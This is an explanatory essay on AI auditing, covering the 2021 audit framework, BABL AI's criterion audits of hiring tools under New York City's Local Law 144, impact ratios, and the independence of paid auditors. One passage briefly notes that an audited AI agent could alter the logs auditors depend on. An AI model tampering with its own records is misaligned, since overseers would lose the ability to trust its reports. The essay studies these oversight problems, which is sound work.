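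A rubric may help auditors agree. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used a published rubric to score 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 60 percent of the time and were within one level 96.7 percent of the time. But in the 2021 framework, a one-level difference can change a cell from low-high to medium-high. If two auditors matched on 60 percent of metric scores and, independently, on 60 percent of relevancy scores, they would produce the same pair in 36 percent of cells. They would agree more often on which cells to flag, because many of the differences would not change that decision.

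The two assessors disagreed mostly about controls that a document described but that they had no way to inspect. By analogy, auditors should find it easier to agree on stability, which they can test directly, than on transparency, which they may have to judge from a company's documents.

The 2021 paper partly addresses disagreement between auditors. Auditors justify their relevancy ratings in writing, and a regulator or standards body can choose the rating scale. The written reasons let a second auditor see where the two disagree, but do not settle who is right.

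Published cases would help too, but neither paper includes any from the authors' own work. Hasan and colleagues used made-up examples because of confidentiality agreements with clients. They also reported about four years of work for clients, so BABL AI probably had clients well before January 2021. The 2021 paper lists the firm as an affiliation of all three authors, so readers could see the connection, but the authors declared no potential conflict of interest. They should have declared one, since they argued that third-party ethical assessments were "clearly sorely needed". The 2022 paper does disclose the work for BABL AI as a conflict of interest.

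### How other researchers have used it

Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also called *The Algorithm Audit*, praised the matrix and the attention to context but mostly restated the paper's argument. Later researchers have tended to borrow parts of the framework. Mökander (2023) adopted its three purposes in *Auditing of AI*. Laine and colleagues adopted some of the transparency metrics, but they describe "transparency of use" as a measure of how algorithms are used, whereas the original metric measures whether people know that an algorithm is in use.

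The most practical use of the 2021 paper was in a stability audit by Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction*. They cited the paper in arguing that auditors should consider stability among their critical metrics. They tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predict job applicants' personalities. Both gave substantially different results for the same person's résumé and LinkedIn profile, and Crystal often scored the same résumé differently as a PDF and as plain text.

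Rhea and colleagues also complained that auditors had many frameworks but "minimal technical guidance". The 2021 framework lacks thresholds for its metrics. For stability, auditors could borrow one from psychological testing, where one standard guideline calls for a reliability of at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, in tests used to make decisions about individuals. Many of the framework's other metrics, however, have no obvious equivalent.

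The gap that Brown, Davidovic and Hasan described still seems to exist. In 2026 Brackmann reviewed 57 papers on auditing and fair design and found plenty of general guidance but no precise procedure for auditing AI systems continuously. Brackmann does not cite the 2021 paper, and the procedure Brackmann proposes has not been tested in the real world either.

Researchers have since come to use "audit" more strictly. The 2021 definition does not require the auditor to be independent. In 2022, Hasan and colleagues reserved "audit" for an independent check against set rules that ends in a verdict of compliant or non-compliant, and used "assessment" for advisory work done for a client. They cited the 2021 paper under assessments. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of software for analysing DNA evidence, also quotes a definition that requires independence, and warns that inadequate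 audits can lend credibility to faulty systems.

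## How does BABL AI carry out audits, and how far can they be trusted?

BABL AI has audited hiring software under a New York City law since 2022. Under the method it published in 2024, the client tests its own system and the auditors check the client's evidence against a list of criteria. A pass is fairly good evidence that the client measured bias and put someone in charge of it, but much weaker evidence that the software treats applicants fairly, because neither the law nor the firm's criteria set a minimum result.

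### The criterion audit

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) calls this method the criterion audit. All six authors, including Brown and Hasan, worked for BABL AI. The paper defines a criterion audit as an independent external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a "normative framework", such as a law or a standard. The auditor uses criteria, conditions that evidence can clearly show to be true or false. A system complies only if it meets all of them.

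A criterion audit needs four features:

- The criteria are standardized and public, so readers can see what the auditor checked.
- The purpose is to measure compliance with a particular framework, or to give assurance about it.
- The auditors have standardized training and accreditation, and follow professional rules on ethics and quality.
- The results are public, at least in part.

The first and third were still partly aspirations in 2024. Lam and colleagues acknowledged that no set of criteria was yet widely used and that auditors learned mostly on the job. The training courses they cited as a promising start included BABL AI's own.

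Lam and colleagues modelled the audit on financial auditing. An outside auditor collects enough evidence to give an opinion on whether a company's accounts contain material misstatements, meaning errors big enough to matter to people who rely on them. Investors and lenders can then act on that opinion without checking the accounts themselves. Lam and colleagues wanted regulators, buyers and the public to be able to rely on AI audits in a similar way.

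The procedure has five steps:

1. **Scoping.** The auditor learns how the system works and how people use it, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. **Documents.** The client submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor reviews it, asks for more if necessary, and forms an initial opinion.
3. **Verification.** The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by reading communication logs or watching the client's staff repeat a calculation, and then reaches a final opinion.
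4. **Report.** The auditor publishes the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The client may first point out factual errors and important omissions.
5. **Certification.** The system gets a certificate showing whether it passed or failed.

A criterion audit differs from the 2021 method mainly in giving a verdict. Under the 2021 method, an auditor uses the relevancy matrix to draw up an open-ended list of risks. For a hiring tool, the list might include a warning that the software marks down people who have been out of work, even if no law mentions this. A criterion auditor would have to act on the problem only if one of the criteria covered it. The criterion audit is narrower, but it gives an employer an answer it can act on and compare with other audits. In practice BABL AI also has a middle verdict. *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision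 tools*, a BABL AI case study on the UK government's website, lists the possible opinions as "Pass", "Minor Remediations" and "Fail".

### Who does the testing?

In a direct assessment, the auditor tests the system or interviews the people it affects. In indirect verification, the client does this work and the auditor checks whether the client did it well and reported it truthfully. Lam and colleagues allowed both, but designed their procedure and their New York criteria for indirect verification.

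One reason they gave was scale, since a company may use dozens or even hundreds of algorithms, and its internal audit team may already produce much of the evidence. They also argued that auditors who run the tests themselves may be too close to them to judge their rigor independently. The case study adds that indirect verification saves time and money and reduces the auditors' liability.

The argument from scale is sound, but the one from independence is less convincing. Indirect verification separates the tester from the judge, but the tester is then the party with the most to gain from a good result. Lam and colleagues conceded that direct assessment may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping.

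Brown has since put more weight on direct testing. In his April 2026 article *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?*, he calls it the "more thorough" option and says clients generally need it to convince a regulator or a large corporate buyer. BABL AI offers both kinds, and most audits take five to eight weeks.

According to the article, the auditors first agree on the framework and terms with the client, then design their checks around the places where serious problems are most likely. They carry out the checks against the firm's criteria and issue a formal report. They work under ISAE 3000, an international standard that accounting firms use for assurance on subjects other than financial statements. Brown at one point describes it as the standard used in financial auditing, but he explains its actual scope later in the article.

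### A hiring tool under Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers automated tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023.

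For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor works out the selection rate of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Dividing a group's rate by the highest group's rate gives the impact ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women:

impact ratio for women = 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8

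The ratio for men is 1. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact on a group. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8, so the tool does not break the rule. Local Law 144 requires the auditor to calculate the ratio and the employer to publish it, but it sets no minimum ratio. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law does not require employers to act on a low ratio, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

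Interpreting the ratio also requires knowing the number of applicants. With 100 people in each group, a standard test gives about a 16 percent chance of a gap at least this large if the tool favours neither sex. With 1,000 in each group, the same ratio of 0.8 would almost certainly not be due to chance. Lam and colleagues therefore require clients to report the uncertainty in their ratios and, for tools that select people, to test whether the differences are statistically significant.

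They derived 14 criteria for the law, in three sections:

| Section | Criteria | What the client has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | 8 | It has defined the tool, the data, the groups and what counts as selection, and has calculated the ratios properly |
| Governance | 3 | A committee or person is accountable for the risk of bias, has defined duties and has carried them out |
| Risk assessment | 3 | It has identified the risks of bias and evaluated them from the viewpoint of several affected groups |

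The law explicitly requires only the disparate impact analysis. Lam and colleagues added the other sections because the ratios depend on judgments, such as whether "selected" means interviewed or hired. In one of their examples, hiring software spreads candidates over several pages, and recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page. If the risk assessment identifies this problem, the auditor checking the ratios should ask whether the client's definition of "selected" accounts for it.

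Even these stricter criteria set no minimum ratio. If a ratio is below 0.8, the client has to justify the group's disadvantage. A tool with a ratio of 0.6 could therefore pass if the auditor accepted the justification.

Indirect verification may not fit the law well. In DCWP's guidance, the calculations are part of the independent auditor's evaluation, but under BABL AI's indirect method, the client does the calculations and the auditor checks them.

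The firm's position on missing demographic data is also open to challenge. Many vendors do not know the race or sex of the applicants their tools assess. In his article, Brown suggests that these vendors either infer the details from other information or find separate test data, and he recommends talking to a privacy professional first. But under the city's written guidance, auditors cannot use inferred data. Lam and colleagues reported that in a public question session and later exchanges, officials suggested an exception for test data. A vendor that infers the details would be relying on that account over the published guidance.

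Enforcement has been weak, but the city has promised to improve it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" after finding at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where DCWP had found one, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In November 2026 the law firm WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and to inventory their automated hiring tools.

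### Can a paid auditor be independent?

BABL AI's clients pay for their own audits, so the firm has a reason to keep them happy. Lam and colleagues argued that financial auditors also take fees from the companies they audit, and that this is acceptable with rigorous safeguards. These could include, they said, bans on selling other services to the same client, legal liability for false assurance, and having the government choose the auditor.

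AI auditing has few of these safeguards. Local Law 144 disqualifies auditors who helped develop or use the tool, or who have a significant financial interest in the employer or vendor. However, the city does not approve auditors, so a company can look for a lenient one. Lam and colleagues called this opinion shopping, a term from finance. They wrote that almost nothing stops auditors from making their audits easy to pass, and that a firm like theirs takes a business risk by adopting stricter independence rules than the law requires. This is a good argument for regulation, but it also means that customers largely have to trust that a firm is strict.

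BABL AI's consulting and training businesses make the problem harder. The 2024 paper disclosed that its authors worked as consultants as well as auditors and had a business interest in audits becoming more common. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper about the leading AI developers, recommends that auditors of frontier AI keep audits strictly separate from consulting and not depend on any one client for a material share of their revenue.

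Brown accepts at least part of this. In his 2026 article, he warns that an audit will lack credibility with regulators if the auditor has a consulting relationship with the vendor. But according to the firm's case study, staff ask prospective clients before an audit whether they have tested their tools enough to qualify, and give guidance if they have not. Explaining what evidence the auditors will need is ordinary preparation, but helping the client produce it would be closer to consulting. In the case study, the firm does not explain how it separates the two.

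### Checking documents

An auditor who mostly reads documents can end up approving whatever the client sends. BABL AI guards against this mainly through its verification step. According to the case study, auditors interview employees, watch some of the analysis and inspect samples of the test data and results. These checks should catch careless work and clumsy deception, but they are less likely to catch a client that has carefully changed the data beforehand. BABL AI admits that companies "can still lie, hide problems, or modify testing results" without being detected.

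*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) raises a similar problem with audits of AI agents. The system under audit usually generates the logs that auditors rely on, and the agent or the company running it could alter them. The paper proposes grading an auditor's independence on a scale. By that reasoning, an indirect audit should probably get a lower grade than one in which the auditor obtains the data separately and runs the tests.

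### What a narrow audit can miss

The best independent evidence on these audits comes from Gerchick and colleagues, who collected 116 bias audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The audits came from 44 reports, of which BABL AI produced about seven (16 percent). The findings below cover all the auditors together, so they are better evidence of the law's limits than of the quality of BABL AI's work.

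Fifty-three percent of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In 83 percent, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, which can change the result a good deal. Suppose that in the earlier example the tool had also assessed 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.67. If it selected all 20, the rate would be 60 out of 120 and the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

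That is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. The figure fell to 28 percent under the assumption that they had the same mix of backgrounds as the known applicants, which is still too high for a ratio just above 0.8 to be reassuring.

The audits have other gaps. They can combine data from several employers, so a good result may be weak evidence about any one of them. The law uses the median score, which may not match the cutoffs employers choose. It also leaves out age and disability.

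Lam and colleagues also criticized the law, saying that it concentrates on disclosing ratios without requiring employers to manage bias, and that an employer can comply even if its tool fails the audit. They warned of "audit-washing", in which an audit distracts from or helps to excuse the harm it was supposed to prevent. Their governance and risk criteria are a partial remedy, and Gerchick and colleagues also recommended that audit reports cover governance. But Lam and colleagues thought that good audits would ultimately depend on better rules and on outside bodies to certify standards and oversee auditors.

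A pass-or-fail verdict can make false assurance worse. Gerchick and colleagues discussed an auditor, which they did not name, that had declared tools "passed" even though demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit by that auditor with a "failed" result. An auditor with no published failures may still be strict, since companies may fix problems first or drop the tool. BABL AI also screens clients before starting an audit, so it should have few failures even if its standards are high. To judge how strict a firm is, outsiders would need to know how many companies it had turned away or failed.

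Clients can also claim more than an audit shows. Harver wrote in *Understanding Your Assessment*, a public summary of BABL AI's audit of the pymetrics hiring assessment, that the annual audit "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant". The audit meets one requirement of one city's law, but it does not establish whether a tool discriminates unlawfully.

### Brown's views on testing AI

Brown has publicly repeated the 2022 paper's advice to assess the risks to people before any technical testing. The example in Ehsan and Brown's podcast episode was Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to flag suspected shoplifters to its staff. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that the company had not taken steps to reduce the risk of harm to customers, and the settlement banned it from using the technology in its stores for five years.

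Brown said BABL AI would first have asked who received the alerts, what training those employees had and whether they understood the system's limits. It would then have tested for known weaknesses, such as lower accuracy for women and people with darker skin. If some bias remained, Rite Aid would have had to decide whether the system was still worth using. Brown guessed that the FTC would have been more lenient if Rite Aid had done all this, but he had not read the full documentation.

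The 2026 article follows the same order. Brown notes that a bias audit starts with a careful risk assessment, but he leaves that for another article and moves on to the choice of metric. He defines bias broadly as any systematic difference in performance between parts of the data. A tool might do worse with a certain résumé format or type of job, and auditors can measure this in the same way as a gap between racial groups. This is useful to a vendor, but the measurement alone does not show which gaps harm people, so the risk assessment still matters.

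Brown wants testers of large language models to concentrate on specific uses. He told Ehsan that trying to test a model for every possible use was "an uphill battle", and compared testing for a specific use to certifying a person for a particular job. For example, a developer might certify a model to give legal advice to lawyers who use it in a set way. Testers could then work out how it might fail in that job and what the consequences would be. Brown still considered general testing important. This seems right, because testers would learn little about a general chatbot, which people can ask about anything, by certifying it for one job.

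In another episode of *Irresponsible AI*, Brown said that responsible AI is needed but that the industry growing up around it is full of hype. He puts the most trust in people who have produced original work, academic or not. He also said that newcomers need only a basic understanding of the technology, since the field already has plenty of engineers and needs other perspectives. An audit team still needs some technical expertise, and according to the 2024 paper, the person who reviews the bias calculations should know data science.

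### Professional and standards bodies

An undated speaker biography from GRC World Forums lists Brown as a fellow of ForHumanity and a founding member of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, which promotes standards for the profession. BABL AI joined a NIST consortium that was part of the US AI Safety Institute. Brown hoped the consortium's working groups would move towards tests for specific uses.

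He also submitted a comment on the New York rules in June 2022, as did ForHumanity, according to DCWP's *Force-fed Products, Open Captioning in Motion Picture Theaters* (2022), a page that covers three sets of rules. ForHumanity asked the city for trained auditors, approved audit rules, a code of ethics and a body to protect auditors' independence, and offered to provide all four for free.

In 2021, Brown co-wrote a ForHumanity report on bias audits under the law, and according to BABL AI's case study, its auditors hold ForHumanity certificates. So he has helped shape standards for a service his company sells. This is hard to avoid in a new profession with few experts, and the standards he has supported are stricter than the law. But Lam and colleagues warned that companies may shape audit standards to suit themselves, and the same caution should apply to audit firms.
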